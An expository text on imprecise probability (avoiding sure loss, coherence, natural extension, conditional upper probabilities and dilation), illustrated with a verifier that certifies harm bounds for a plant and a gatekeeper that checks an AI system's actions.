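$$\sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\left[\overline{P}(f_i) - f_i(\omega)\right] \geq 0.$$

This rearranges to $E_p(f_i) \leq \overline{P}(f_i)$, so p satisfies every bound.

According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a system of prices that is open to sure loss is irrational whether the betting is real or artificial. Sure loss matters even to people who never intend to bet because, by the theorem, a package of bets that is sure to lose proves that the bounds cannot all be true. If harm at the plant has a probability, it cannot be both at most .010 and at least .015.

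A verifier who computes every bound from one non-empty credal set avoids sure loss, because each member of the set satisfies all the bounds. Contradictions come from errors or from combining certificates based on different world models. A single bound on harm always avoids sure loss, and several bounds can avoid it together even if some of them could be tightened.

The check is a linear program, and *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) compares ways of solving it quickly. The result is either a list of quantities that produces a sure loss or a distribution that satisfies every bound, and other people can confirm either one by arithmetic.

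### How contradictory bounds imply every other bound

Contradictory bounds are worse than a vacuous bound of 1, which is useless but gives nobody false confidence. Anyone who reasons correctly from contradictory bounds can "prove" that harm is as unlikely as they wish.

Take the operator's bounds of .010 on harm and .985 on a normal finish, and suppose the operator sells three harm tickets and two no-harm tickets. At the stated prices, these bring in

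$$3 \times .010 + 2 \times .985 = 2.$$

After a normal finish the operator pays out 2 and breaks even, and after harm they pay out 3 and lose 1. The result is the same as giving away one harm ticket. At prices slightly above the two bounds, the package amounts to selling a harm ticket for slightly more than 0. The operator's selling price for the harm ticket is therefore 0, the same bound a verifier reports after proving that harm cannot happen.

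Each additional pair of one harm ticket and one no-harm ticket lowers the implied price by another .005. With four harm tickets and three no-harm tickets, the operator is in effect paying someone .005 to take a harm ticket. Probabilities can't be negative, so the contradiction is obvious. But a computer searching for a proof of a target such as .001 might stop before then. It could report that 2.8 harm tickets and 1.8 no-harm tickets are equivalent to one harm ticket sold for .001, and anyone who checked the arithmetic would find it correct.

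The same trick works for events that have nothing to do with the plant. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if a distant river floods. Anyone would sell it for 1, since the seller cannot lose. If the operator also sells 180 pairs of harm and no-harm tickets, they lose a further .005 on each pair, or .90 in total. The combination is equivalent to selling the flood ticket for .10, so the two certificates about the plant imply that the probability of a flood is at most .10. In general, if some package loses at least δ in every outcome, then n copies of it, together with the sale of any gamble f at its highest possible payoff, imply

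$$\overline{P}(f) \leq \sup f - n\delta.$$

The right-hand side decreases without bound as n grows. Miranda gives the equivalent result for buying prices, which become infinite for every gamble. Similarly, in classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement.

The objection that no real seller would deal in hundreds of packages has some force against the flood example, which needs 180 pairs of tickets, but much less against the harm bound of 0, which needs only five tickets.

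### Repairing contradictory bounds

Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, describe how to find and repair a contradiction. The bounds that appear in a losing package with positive quantities are mutually inconsistent, so at least one of them must be changed. This narrows the search when there are hundreds of certificates, only a few of which conflict, but it does not identify which bound is wrong. In the auditors' example, all three bounds appear in equal quantities, and raising any one of them to .8 would remove the contradiction.

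Walley and colleagues also suggest two automatic repairs, which they state for lower probabilities. One reduces every lower probability by the same amount and the other by the same proportion, in each case by the least that restores consistency. For the three auditors, both methods give the same result, and each upper bound rises from .6 to about .667. The results differ considerably for the operator, whose lower probabilities of .990 for a normal finish and .015 for harm add up to 1.005.

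| | Upper bound on harm | Upper bound on a normal finish |
|---|---|---|
| Original certificates | .0100 | .9850 |
| Same amount off each lower probability | .0125 | .9875 |
| Same proportion off each lower probability | .0149 | .9851 |
| Bounds that hold under both models | .0150 | .9900 |

Both automatic repairs avoid sure loss, but neither gives a safe bound on harm, because Model 2 gives harm a probability of .015 and neither repair rules that model out. The repairs use only the certified numbers, so they spread the conflict across those numbers as if it were a small numerical error, when the two teams actually relied on different models. To get a bound that holds under both models, someone has to go back to them and take the larger probability of harm, .015.

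## Coherence: what one set of harm bounds implies about others

Bounds that avoid sure loss can still be incoherent. Suppose three new certificates for the plant put the probability of a leak at .004 or less, of a fire at .006 or less, and of harm at .015 or less. One distribution satisfies all three (a leak with probability .004, a fire with probability .006 and a normal finish with probability .990), so an agent who adopts them as selling prices is safe from sure loss. But if .015 is the agent's infimum selling price for the harm ticket, the agent turns down an offer of .012. The buyer can then pay .0045 for a leak ticket and .0065 for a fire ticket. Each run ends in only one way, so the two tickets together pay 1 after harm and 0 after a normal finish. The agent has therefore sold the equivalent of a harm ticket for .011 after refusing .012 for the ticket itself.

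The buyer can bring the total as close to .010 as they like by offering prices closer to .004 and .006. The agent is therefore disposed to sell a harm ticket at any price above .010, so .015 is not the infimum. Coherence rules this out by requiring that no combination of the agent's other accepted transactions improves on a stated price.

### The coherence condition

Suppose an agent has stated upper previsions for some gambles. As in the condition for avoiding sure loss, a buyer chooses gambles f₁ to fₙ and a quantity λᵢ ≥ 0 of each. We now also pick one gamble f₀ from the agent's list, with a quantity λ₀ ≥ 0, and subtract the gain from selling it at its stated price. The upper previsions are coherent if, for every such choice,

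$$\sup_{\omega} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \left[\overline{P}(f_i) - f_i(\omega)\right] - \lambda_0\left[\overline{P}(f_0) - f_0(\omega)\right] \right\} \geq 0.$$

Setting λ₀ = 0 in the coherence condition gives the condition for avoiding sure loss, so coherent prices always avoid sure loss. For the three certificates, let the agent sell one leak ticket and one fire ticket, and let f₀ be one harm ticket. The payoffs cancel in every outcome, leaving .004 + .006 − .015 = −.005, so the coherence condition fails.

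The subtraction compares two ways of selling. If the left-hand side is negative and λ₀ is positive, then selling f₁ to fₙ brings in less, in every outcome, than selling f₀ at its stated price. That leaves room for some small δ > 0 such that, in every outcome,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \left[\overline{P}(f_i) + \delta - f_i(\omega)\right] \leq \lambda_0\left[\overline{P}(f_0) - \delta - f_0(\omega)\right].$$

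The agent accepts every sale on the left because each price is above the stated one. The transaction on the right always pays at least as much, so the agent should accept it too. But it is a sale of f₀ at a price below the supposed infimum.

Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, point out that avoiding sure loss involves bets on one side only, while coherence also allows at most one bet on the other side. The limit matters because allowing any number of bets on both sides would turn every price into one of de Finetti's fair prices. The upper probabilities from the original three models were .008 for a leak, .010 for a fire and .015 for harm. Someone who sold a harm ticket for .015 and bought a leak ticket for .008 and a fire ticket for .010 would lose .003 whatever happened. This doesn't count against the three numbers, because an agent who would sell a leak ticket above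 .008 has not promised to buy one at that price.

Selling prices can produce a sure loss only if they are too low, but coherence also rules out prices that are too high. Pelessoni and Vicig note that prices that avoid sure loss can still fall outside the range of possible payoffs, or be lower for a gamble that always pays more. For example, an upper probability of 1.3 for harm avoids sure loss. So do upper probabilities of .020 for fire and .015 for harm, even though every fire is a harm.

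Too high a price is a minor fault in a safety bound. The three new certificates may all be true, and on the non-exhaustive reading, .015 is just a limit that anyone could tighten by adding two numbers.

### Natural extension

The tightening has a general method, called natural extension. For any gamble f, whether or not the agent has already priced it, the method finds the lowest selling price that follows from the stated prices:

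$$\overline{E}(f) = \inf_{\lambda_i \geq 0} \; \sup_{\omega} \left\{ f(\omega) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \left[\overline{P}(f_i) - f_i(\omega)\right] \right\}.$$

The formula comes from considering when the agent should sell f for μ, which changes their wealth by μ − f. They should accept this sale if it is at least as good in every outcome as some package of sales they already accept. For a given package, the smallest μ that meets this condition is the largest value, over the outcomes, of f plus the package's gain. Taking the infimum over packages then gives the lowest price.

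The table applies this to the harm ticket and the three new certificates. Each middle column gives the ticket's payoff plus the gain from the package.

| Package of sales | N | L | F | Price it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One leak ticket | .004 | .004 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| One harm ticket | .015 | .015 | .015 | .015 |
| One leak ticket and one fire ticket | .010 | .010 | .010 | .010 |

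No package supports a price below .010. Under the distribution that gives a leak .004 and a fire .006, the harm ticket has an expected value of .010, and none of the sales has a negative expected gain. The ticket plus any package therefore has an expected value of at least .010, so it must be worth at least that much in some outcome. Natural extension replaces .015 with .010 and leaves the bounds on leaks and fires unchanged. According to Pelessoni and Vicig, natural extension can also be used to test coherence, because prices are coherent exactly when it leaves all of them unchanged.

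An implied price can come from comparing two bets, as well as from adding up tickets. In Miranda's game-show example, Jack will pay up to €5,000 for a prize that pays €10,000 on a green ball, €5,000 on a red one and nothing on a black one. He also names €6,000 as his lowest price for selling a second prize, which pays nothing on green, €5,000 on red and €9,000 on black. Buying the first prize for €5,000 would change his wealth by +€5,000, €0 or −€5,000. Selling the second for €5,000 would change it by +€5,000, €0 or −€4,000, which is at least as good whichever colour is drawn. His buying price for the first prize therefore commits him to sell the second for anything above €5,000, not just for €6,000 or more.

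Natural extension adds no assumptions to the stated prices, so its results can look weak. Suppose the plant's alarm and its shut-off valve each fail with a probability of at most .01. Natural extension gives an upper bound of .01 on the probability that both fail, because the two stated bounds allow the alarm and the valve to always fail together. An engineer who multiplied the bounds to get .0001 would be adding an assumption, such as independence. In a similar example from Walley, two events each have a probability of exactly ½. Without information about how they are related, the probability that both occur can be anything from 0 to ½.

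Walley answers the complaint about weak results with a consistency principle. If a new judgement is consistent with the old ones, it should also be consistent with what we infer from them. Multiplying the bounds violates this principle. The engineer might later find that the alarm and the valve share a power supply, and judge that they fail together with a probability of at least .005. That judgement is consistent with both original bounds but contradicts their product, .0001. Walley says that natural extension gives the most precise conclusions the principle allows, so anyone who wants a tighter bound has to add a judgement, such as independence, and defend it.

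### Three axioms for upper previsions

The coherence condition becomes simpler when the agent has priced a linear space of gambles, a collection that contains every sum and multiple of its members. The collection of all gambles on the plant is a linear space, but the collection of tickets is not, because a leak ticket plus a harm ticket pays 2 after a leak and no ticket pays 2. T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman state Walley's three axioms for selling prices in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020). Each axiom follows from the coherence condition by a suitable choice of transactions.

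1. An upper prevision never exceeds the largest payoff: $\overline{P}(f) \leq \sup f$. To derive this, sell nothing and let f₀ be one unit of f. The left-hand side of the condition is then sup f − P̄(f), which must be at least 0.
2. Prices scale with the size of the gamble: $\overline{P}(\lambda f) = \lambda\overline{P}(f)$ for λ > 0. This is positive homogeneity. Selling λ units of f, with one unit of λf as f₀, leaves λP̄(f) − P̄(λf) in every outcome. Exchanging the roles of f and λf leaves the same quantity with the opposite sign. Neither can be negative, so both are 0.
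3. A combined gamble never has a higher price than its parts: $\overline{P}(f + g) \leq \overline{P}(f) + \overline{P}(g)$. This is subadditivity. Selling f and g separately, with f + g as f₀, leaves P̄(f) + P̄(g) − P̄(f + g) in every outcome.

The axioms are also sufficient. Let g be the sum of the gambles λᵢfᵢ that a buyer chooses. Splitting λ₀f₀ into g and λ₀f₀ − g, and then using all three axioms, gives

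$$\lambda_0\overline{P}(f_0) \leq \overline{P}(g) + \overline{P}(\lambda_0 f_0 - g) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\overline{P}(f_i) + \sup(\lambda_0 f_0 - g),$$

and moving everything to the right-hand side turns this into the coherence condition.

T'Joens and colleagues list several consequences of coherence. If gamble f never pays more than gamble g, the price of f cannot exceed the price of g. For example, if every fire counts as harm, the bound on fire cannot be .020 when the bound on harm is .015. Adding a guaranteed payment of 5 to a gamble raises its price by exactly 5.

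For a single probability distribution, subadditivity holds with equality, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A credal set differs in that the upper bound on a sum can be less than the sum of the upper bounds, which is why the original plant's bounds on leaks and fires add up to more than its bound on harm.

### The envelope theorem

Williams's envelope theorem connects these prices with sets of distributions. Let $\mathcal{M}(\overline{P})$ be the set of all distributions that satisfy every one of the agent's bounds. The upper previsions are coherent if and only if this set is non-empty and, for every gamble f that the agent has priced,

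$$\overline{P}(f) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}(\overline{P})} E_p(f).$$

The proof is short when there are finitely many bounds and outcomes. Suppose that each price is a maximum of this kind, and let p be a distribution that attains the maximum for f₀. Under p, selling f₀ has an expected gain of 0, and the other sales have expected gains of at least 0. The expression in the coherence condition therefore has a non-negative expected value, so it cannot be negative in every outcome.

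For the converse, suppose the prices are coherent. Subtracting the gain from selling f₀ is the same as adding the gain from buying it at the same price, so coherence means that the agent would still avoid sure loss if they sold everything at the stated prices and also bought f₀ at its stated price. By the theorem on avoiding sure loss, some distribution satisfies all the selling bounds and also gives f₀ an expected value of at least P̄(f₀). The selling bound for f₀ requires this expected value to be at most P̄(f₀), so it equals P̄(f₀).

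The theorem lets us picture the three new certificates by plotting the probability of a leak against that of a fire. The distributions that satisfy the certificates fill a rectangle .004 wide and .006 high. The bound on harm is the line where the two probabilities add up to .015, which passes outside the rectangle without touching it. Natural extension moves this line inwards until it meets the corner, where the sum is .010. Bounds avoid sure loss when at least one distribution satisfies them all, and they are coherent when every bound also touches the set of such distributions.

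Recent work uses the theorem in more general settings. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) applies it to an infinite sequence of gambles, showing that a list of numbers can be the gambles' largest expected values over some credal set exactly when it meets Walley's condition. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) states the version for buying prices, in which each coherent system of prices corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set.

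### Prices, credal sets and desirable gambles

When the agent has priced every gamble, there are three equivalent ways to describe their position: a coherent system of prices, a credal set, and a set of almost desirable gambles. The credal set $\mathcal{M}$ consists of the distributions that satisfy all the prices. The corresponding set of almost desirable gambles is

$$\mathcal{D} = \{g : E_p(g) \geq 0 \text{ for every } p \in \mathcal{M}\},$$

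and we can recover the prices from it as $\overline{P}(f) = \min\{\mu : \mu - f \in \mathcal{D}\}$. For the original plant, a gamble belongs to $\mathcal{D}$ when its expected value is at least 0 under each of the three models. Selling the harm ticket for .015 therefore belongs to the set, and selling it for .014 does not.

Miranda requires a coherent set of this kind to satisfy the two axioms about multiples and sums, and to contain every gamble that is certain to gain and none that is certain to lose. It must also contain a gamble if adding a positive amount to the gamble, however small, always produces a member. Geometrically, the set is a closed convex cone.

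Prices correspond one-to-one with sets of distributions only when the sets are closed and convex, as credal sets are. Otherwise, different sets can give the same one-sided prices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In one of Walley's examples, someone tosses a fair coin and then places it by hand for the second "toss", either copying or reversing the first result. An agent who knows that the second result will either match or reverse the first has the same prices as an agent who knows only that each toss is fair, and not how the two are related. Similarly, the verifier's prices are the same whether the verifier thinks that one of the three plant models is exactly right or also takes their mixtures seriously.

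Sets of desirable gambles can carry more information than prices because they can specify which gambles on the boundary the agent would accept, such as the sale at exactly .015. Walley recommends them as a basis for a unified theory, partly because the extra information determines prices conditional on events of probability zero. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) take the same view in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*. They build a theory of preference on desirability, which they describe as a commitment to accept whatever gain or loss a gamble eventually brings. For a bound on harm, the difference is small because it only concerns whether the agent would trade at the exact price.

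### Coherent risk measures in finance

Finance has an equivalent theory. A risk measure assigns to each financial position X a number ρ(X), the smallest amount of money that would make X acceptable if someone added it. In the late 1990s Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed axioms for "coherent" risk measures without connecting them to Walley's theory. Pelessoni and Vicig explain the connection, which is that the risk of a position is the upper prevision of the corresponding loss:

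$$\rho(X) = \overline{P}(-X).$$

Someone who has sold the 1,000-unit harm ticket and spent the proceeds holds the position −f, where f is the ticket. Under the original three models, the risk of this position is P̄(f) = 15. By the envelope theorem, a bank that uses a coherent risk measure in effect calculates its largest expected loss over a set of scenarios, as the verifier does for harm. Adding 15 units to the position makes it acceptable in expectation under every model, but 15 units would not cover the 1,000 that the seller owes after a fire.

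The two theories also share a disputed axiom, positive homogeneity. Pelessoni and Vicig discuss "convex" risk measures, which drop it because the risk of a large position can grow faster than its size. For instance, an investor who has to sell a big holding at once may get a worse price for each unit.

### How event bounds lose information about severity

So far every harm has counted equally. Now suppose that a leak causes 10 units of damage, a fire causes 8 and a normal finish causes none. The expected damage is

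- 10 × .008 + 8 × .002 = .096 under model 1,
- 10 × .005 + 8 × .010 = .130 under model 2,
- 10 × .002 + 8 × .006 = .068 under model 3.

The upper prevision of the damage is therefore .130. But someone who knows only the verifier's upper and lower probabilities for events, and not the credal set behind them, can't calculate that number.

The damage gamble can be sold as a package of tickets. Eight harm tickets pay 8 after either a leak or a fire, and two leak tickets pay another 2 after a leak. At the stated prices, the package costs 8 × .015 + 2 × .008 = .136. No cheaper package exists, because a distribution that assigns .008 to a leak, .007 to a fire and .985 to a normal finish satisfies all the event bounds and has an expected damage of exactly .136. That distribution is not in the credal set, because only model 1 gives a leak a probability of .008, and it gives a fire a probability of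 just .002. The event bounds include the highest probability of a leak and the highest probability of harm, but not the fact that these come from different models.

The harm bound of .015 on its own allows every harm to be a leak, so the implied bound is looser still, at .150.

With a single distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes determine every expected value. Miranda explains that upper and lower probabilities do not, because they are not additive, and that this is why Walley's theory starts with gambles instead of events.

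The difference of .006 in the plant is small, but the lost information can also affect which option someone prefers. In Walley's football example, a person judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. Under these judgements, a gamble that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lowest expected value of 0. If the person writes down only the upper and lower probabilities of the three results, the lowest expected value falls to −1/6, because those bounds allow a win to have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw had ruled out.

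If severity matters, a verifier can avoid this by publishing its credal set or by bounding the expected damage directly. Either way, someone has to put the damage from a leak and from a fire on one scale, which a bound on the probability of harm doesn't require.

### Why any single bound on harm is coherent

Coherence restricts how prices relate to one another, so it barely restricts a single price. Suppose an agent states only one upper probability c for harm, with 0 ≤ c ≤ 1, and that both harm and a normal finish are possible. Every transaction in the coherence condition then amounts to selling a net quantity k of harm tickets, where a negative k means buying. The gain is kc after a normal finish and k(c − 1) after harm. If k is positive, the gain after a normal finish is at least 0, and if k is negative, the gain after harm is at least 0. No transaction therefore loses in both cases, so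 the condition holds for every c from 0 to 1.

Bounds of .000001, .015 and .9 are thus equally coherent. The only coherent bound would be 0 if harm were impossible and 1 if it were certain, but nobody needs a verifier in those cases. Coherence can't show that a bound is low enough for the plant to operate, since that depends on how bad the harm is and what the alternatives are. It also can't show that the evidence supports the bound.

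A set of harm bounds can be coherent and still be wrong, however many bounds it contains. By the envelope theorem, prices calculated from any single probability distribution are coherent, even if the distribution is absurd. For example, a model in which fires never happen gives a coherent set of certificates for a fireworks factory.

Miranda distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Internal rationality is a model's consistency with itself, which Walley's theory expresses as coherence. External rationality is the model's consistency with the available evidence, and it is the reason the theory allows imprecision. Walley accepts that coherence may be too weak to characterise rational reasoning fully. Miranda mentions requirements that could supplement it, such as judgements of symmetry or independence, but treats coherence as the minimum.

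For the original plant, a team that certified .008 from model 3 alone would be just as coherent as one that certified .015 from all three models, so the case against .008 has to come from the evidence. A hundred runs without harm would not be enough, because such a record is unsurprising under model 2 as well.

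## Conditional bounds as bets that are called off if the action is not taken

A gatekeeper that checks an AI system's actions one at a time needs a bound on the probability of harm given that the system takes a particular action. It can't rely on the probability that the system both takes the action and causes harm, because that probability is low for any action the system rarely takes, even a dangerous one. Suppose the plant's AI opens a relief valve in one run out of a thousand, and opening it leads to harm nine times out of ten. The probability of "valve opened and harm" is only 0.0009, but the gatekeeper should still stop the AI from opening the valve.

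In Walley's theory, the bound that the gatekeeper needs is the price of a different ticket, the called-off harm ticket. It pays 1 if the AI takes the action (event A) and harm occurs. If the AI doesn't take the action, the seller cancels the bet and refunds the price.

### The price of a called-off ticket

Let $I_A$ be the gamble that pays 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise, and let $I_H$ be the harm ticket. Someone who sells the called-off ticket for μ changes their wealth by $I_A(\mu - I_H)$. They gain μ if the AI takes the action without harm, lose 1 − μ if harm occurs, and break even if the AI does something else. De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise probability trees*, define conditional prices for gambles in general. For the harm ticket, their definition gives the conditional upper probability

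$$\overline{P}(H \mid A) = \inf\{\mu : I_A(\mu - I_H) \text{ is desirable}\}.$$

Suppose two models of the plant's AI have passed the verifier's checks.

| | A and harm | A without harm | No A | Harm given A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | .002 | .198 | .800 | .010 |
| Model 2 | .010 | .490 | .500 | .020 |

An agent who trades on these models would sell a plain ticket on "A and harm" at any price above .010. The called-off ticket pays out in the same circumstances, but its seller keeps the price only if the AI takes the action, so the seller must charge more. At a price of .015, the seller's expected gain is .2 × .015 − .002 = .001 under model 1 and .5 × .015 − .010 = −.0025 under model 2, so the agent has not promised to sell. At .025, the expected gains are .003 and .0025. The lowest expected gain is 0 at a price of .020, and the agent would sell at any higher price.

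Confusing the two tickets gives a bound that is too low. An operator who mistook .010 for the conditional bound and sold the called-off ticket for .012 would have an expected loss of .004 under model 2.

### The generalised Bayes rule

The calculation above is an instance of the generalised Bayes rule. Whenever the lower probability of A is positive, the conditional upper probability is the only price μ that satisfies

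$$\underline{P}\big(I_A(\mu - I_H)\big) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \left[\mu\, p(A) - p(A \text{ and } H)\right] = 0.$$

The smallest expected gain at the agent's stated price must be 0. If it were positive, a slightly lower price would still give a positive expected gain under every distribution, so the agent would accept that price too, and the stated price would not be the infimum. If it were negative, it would still be negative at a slightly higher price. The agent has promised to sell at that higher price, and this promise would contradict their unconditional prices.

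Only one price can meet this condition, because raising μ by ε raises the expected gain under each distribution by εp(A), which is at least ε times the lower probability of A. The expected gain also equals p(A) times the difference between μ and p(H | A), so the smallest gain reaches 0 when μ equals the largest conditional probability:

$$\overline{P}(H \mid A) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{p(A \text{ and } H)}{p(A)}.$$

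The verifier can thus apply Bayes' rule to each distribution and report the largest result. As before, it only needs to check the corners of the credal set, because the conditional probability under a mixture is still an average of the corner values. That average gives more weight to the model that makes the action more likely. An equal mixture of the two models therefore gives .006/.350, or about .017, rather than the unweighted average of .015.

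Dividing one published bound by another does not always give the correct conditional bound. It works for the two models, where .010/.500 = .020, because both of the largest values come from model 2. But in Miranda's example of a three-horse race, the lower probability that horse a wins is .1, and the lower probability that either a or b wins is .4. If horse c withdraws, division gives a buying price of .25 for a ticket on a. The correct price is .2, because b's probability could be as high as .4 while a's is .1.

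### Vetoed actions and actions with probability zero

When a gatekeeper vetoes an action, the buyer of the called-off ticket gets a refund and nobody finds out whether the price was right. This makes it hard to detect a bound that is too high, because the gatekeeper vetoes the action and nothing that happens afterwards can show that it was safe. If the bound is too low, the gatekeeper may approve the action, and the harm that follows can expose the mistake.

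A related problem arises when a model gives the action a probability of 0. Suppose we add a third model, in which the AI never takes the action. Under that model, selling the called-off ticket has an expected gain of 0 at every price, so the equation in the generalised Bayes rule holds for every price from .020 to 1. Miranda explains that the least committal coherent choice in such cases is vacuous. Coherence therefore does not commit the agent to any bound below 1, even though both models in which the AI can take the action put the probability of harm at .020 or less. This could easily happen in practice, because developers train AI systems not to take dangerous actions, and a model of a well-trained system might reasonably give such actions a probability of 0.

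One remedy, called regular extension, drops the distributions that give the action a probability of 0 and conditions the rest on the action. This restores the bound of .020. The remedy is coherent here, but the agent's unconditional prices did not require it, so adopting it is an additional commitment.

Another remedy is to treat the action as an input, as the world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does, and not give it a probability. De Cooman and Hermans build whole trees in a similar way, with a separate set of acceptable gambles for each situation a process might reach. Treating the action as an input seems better for a gatekeeper, which decides whether the action happens and would otherwise need a probability for its own decision.

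### The price now and the price after the action

A conditional bound of .020 could describe what the agent would do today or what they will do once the AI has acted. De Cooman and Hermans distinguish three readings:

- On the contingent reading, .020 is today's price for a ticket that the seller will cancel unless the AI takes the action.
- On the updating reading, .020 is the price that the agent, as of today, would accept for a harm ticket after learning that the AI took the action, and nothing else.
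- On the dynamic reading, .020 is the price that the agent will in fact accept after the AI takes the action.

Walley's updating principle equates the contingent and updating prices. More exactly, an agent is disposed now to accept a gamble f on learning A if and only if $I_A f$ is desirable to them now. This is plausible because both deals pay whatever f pays if the AI takes the action, and nothing otherwise.

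The principle doesn't cover the dynamic price, and De Cooman and Hermans see no obvious reason why it should match the other two. Suppose a verifier certifies .020 on Monday. On Tuesday the AI takes the action while an alarm is sounding, and the operator wants .050 for a harm ticket. The operator has learned more than A, so Tuesday's price does not show that Monday's was wrong. Real operators nearly always learn more than A, even if they learn only when the AI acted. Someone who wants to rely on .020 on Tuesday therefore needs an explicit promise that the bound will still apply, or a new bound that takes the alarm into account.

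### Combining conditional prices

If an agent would accept a gamble after every possible observation, it seems they should accept it now. This requirement is called conglomerability. With finitely many possible observations, conglomerability follows from the axiom that the sum of desirable gambles is desirable, because the called-off versions of a gamble add up to the gamble itself.

A verifier can use this to build an overall bound from conditional ones, but the result may be looser than necessary. De Cooman and Hermans illustrate this with an urn of red, green and blue balls and an agent who would pay up to ¼ for a ticket on any one colour. A colour-blind observer will tell the agent only whether the ball is blue. The agent would then pay up to ⅓ for the green ticket if the ball is not blue, and 0 if it is. The lower probability that the ball is not blue is ½, so combining the two stages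 gives a price of ⅓ × ½ = ⅙, although the agent would pay ¼ for the ticket at the outset. Upper bounds on harm err in the opposite direction, so a bound assembled in stages can be too high but not too low.

With infinitely many possible observations, conglomerability no longer follows from adding up finitely many gambles. Walley makes it an axiom, while Williams, like de Finetti, does not. Zaffalon and Miranda note that the requirement looks innocuous but has caused almost a century of controversy. Pelessoni and Vicig (2009), in *Williams coherence and beyond*, describe de Finetti's 1930 example, in which someone picks a positive whole number at random and the probability of an odd number is ½. The numbers can be sorted into groups with one odd number and two even ones, such as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8} and {5, 10, 12}. Given any group, the probability of an odd number is ⅓, so an agent would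 sell a ticket on "odd" for .4 after learning the group, whichever it was, but not before. Williams's theory allows these prices and Walley's forbids them. Pelessoni and Vicig would not rule them out in advance, and they point out that the envelope theorem always holds in Williams's theory but can fail in Walley's. Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Conglomerable coherence*, favour requiring conglomerability for agents who decide now to act on their called-off prices later, because their present and future choices can otherwise conflict. They also show that Walley's definition of coherence misses some of the consequences of conglomerability. The dispute does not affect the plant, because the two theories agree when the number of outcomes is finite.

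### Dilation: when every test result raises the bound

The converse of conglomerability can fail even with two possible observations. An agent may accept a gamble now and yet have no commitment to accept it after either observation. Walley's coin, placed by hand for the second "toss", shows how, if all we know is that each result is heads with probability ½. Let t be the probability that the second result matches the first. The probability of heads on the second toss is

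$$\tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - t) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever the value of t. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second becomes t, and if it lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − t. Since t could be anything from 0 to 1, a probability of exactly ½ turns into the whole range from 0 to 1 after either result.

Dilation occurs when the interval between the lower and upper probabilities of an event widens whichever observation someone makes. For a verifier, this means a bound on harm can rise whatever a test shows. Suppose the plant has a pressure gauge that reads high in half of all runs and low in the other half. High pressure is dangerous, but an engineer may have fitted the gauge backwards.

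| | Harm overall | Harm given a high reading | Harm given a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge fitted correctly | .010 | .018 | .002 |
| Gauge fitted backwards | .010 | .002 | .018 |
| Upper probability | .010 | .018 | .018 |

If the plant's rules allow a run only when the bound is .015 or less, the run can go ahead as long as nobody reads the gauge, because either reading would raise the bound above .015.

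In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) work out when a set built from two models dilates. The models must differ on which result is the bad sign, as they do for the gauge, and this difference must be large compared with any difference between their overall probabilities of harm. If a high reading were the bad sign under both models, the set could not dilate.

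Making the credal set smaller doesn't necessarily prevent dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, for a broad class of sets centred on a uniform distribution, immunity to dilation depends on the set's shape and not its size. They also prove that if any event in a model has an imprecise probability, adding independent coin flips to the model always creates some event that dilates. But nobody may care about that event, and they had no measure of how often dilation affects the events of interest. They advised statisticians not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it either.

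### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White argued that dilation shows something wrong with imprecise probabilities. Anna Mahtani describes his puzzle in a handbook chapter, also titled *Imprecise Probabilities*. You have no evidence about some claim, but I know whether it is true. I paint over both sides of a fair coin, then write the claim on the heads side if it is true or on the tails side if it is false, and its negation on the other side. I toss the coin, and it lands with the claim showing. Before the toss, your probability for heads was ½. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so if you still have no opinion about the claim, your probability for heads must range from 0 to 1.

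White finds this absurd, because seeing the claim seems to give you no evidence about how the coin landed. James Joyce and Scott Sturgeon reply that it does. In Mahtani's version of their argument, the claim is that you have just won the lottery. You would be almost sure that I had written it on the tails side, so seeing it would be strong evidence of tails. When you know nothing about the claim, seeing it is still evidence, but you can't tell whether it favors heads or tails, or how strongly. The gauge supports this reply, because a high reading is evidence about the danger, but until somebody checks how the engineer fitted the gauge, it could mean more danger or less.

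White's other argument uses the reflection principle, which says that your present probability should match what you expect your future probability to be. You know that your probability for heads will range from 0 to 1 whichever side lands up, so the principle implies that it should already have that range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of imprecise probabilities answer that every distribution in the set satisfies the principle. In the gauge example, the average of .018 and .002 is .010 under both models. The defenders add that the two possible sets of distributions after the toss differ, even though both give heads the same range.

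This seems a good answer for a verifier. No model gives an overall probability of harm of .018, so raising the bound before the test would be a mistake. The two bounds of .018 after the test also reflect different dangers, since the worry after a high reading is that the gauge is correct, and after a low reading that it is backwards.

Others deny that the observation creates new uncertainty. In a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld, Constantinos Goutis argued that the imprecision was already in the probability of both events together, and that conditioning only reveals it. Richard Bradley later made a similar point about the painted coin, saying that your probability for heads given that the claim shows was imprecise all along. The table for the gauge fits this description, since it had both columns of conditional probabilities before anyone took a reading.

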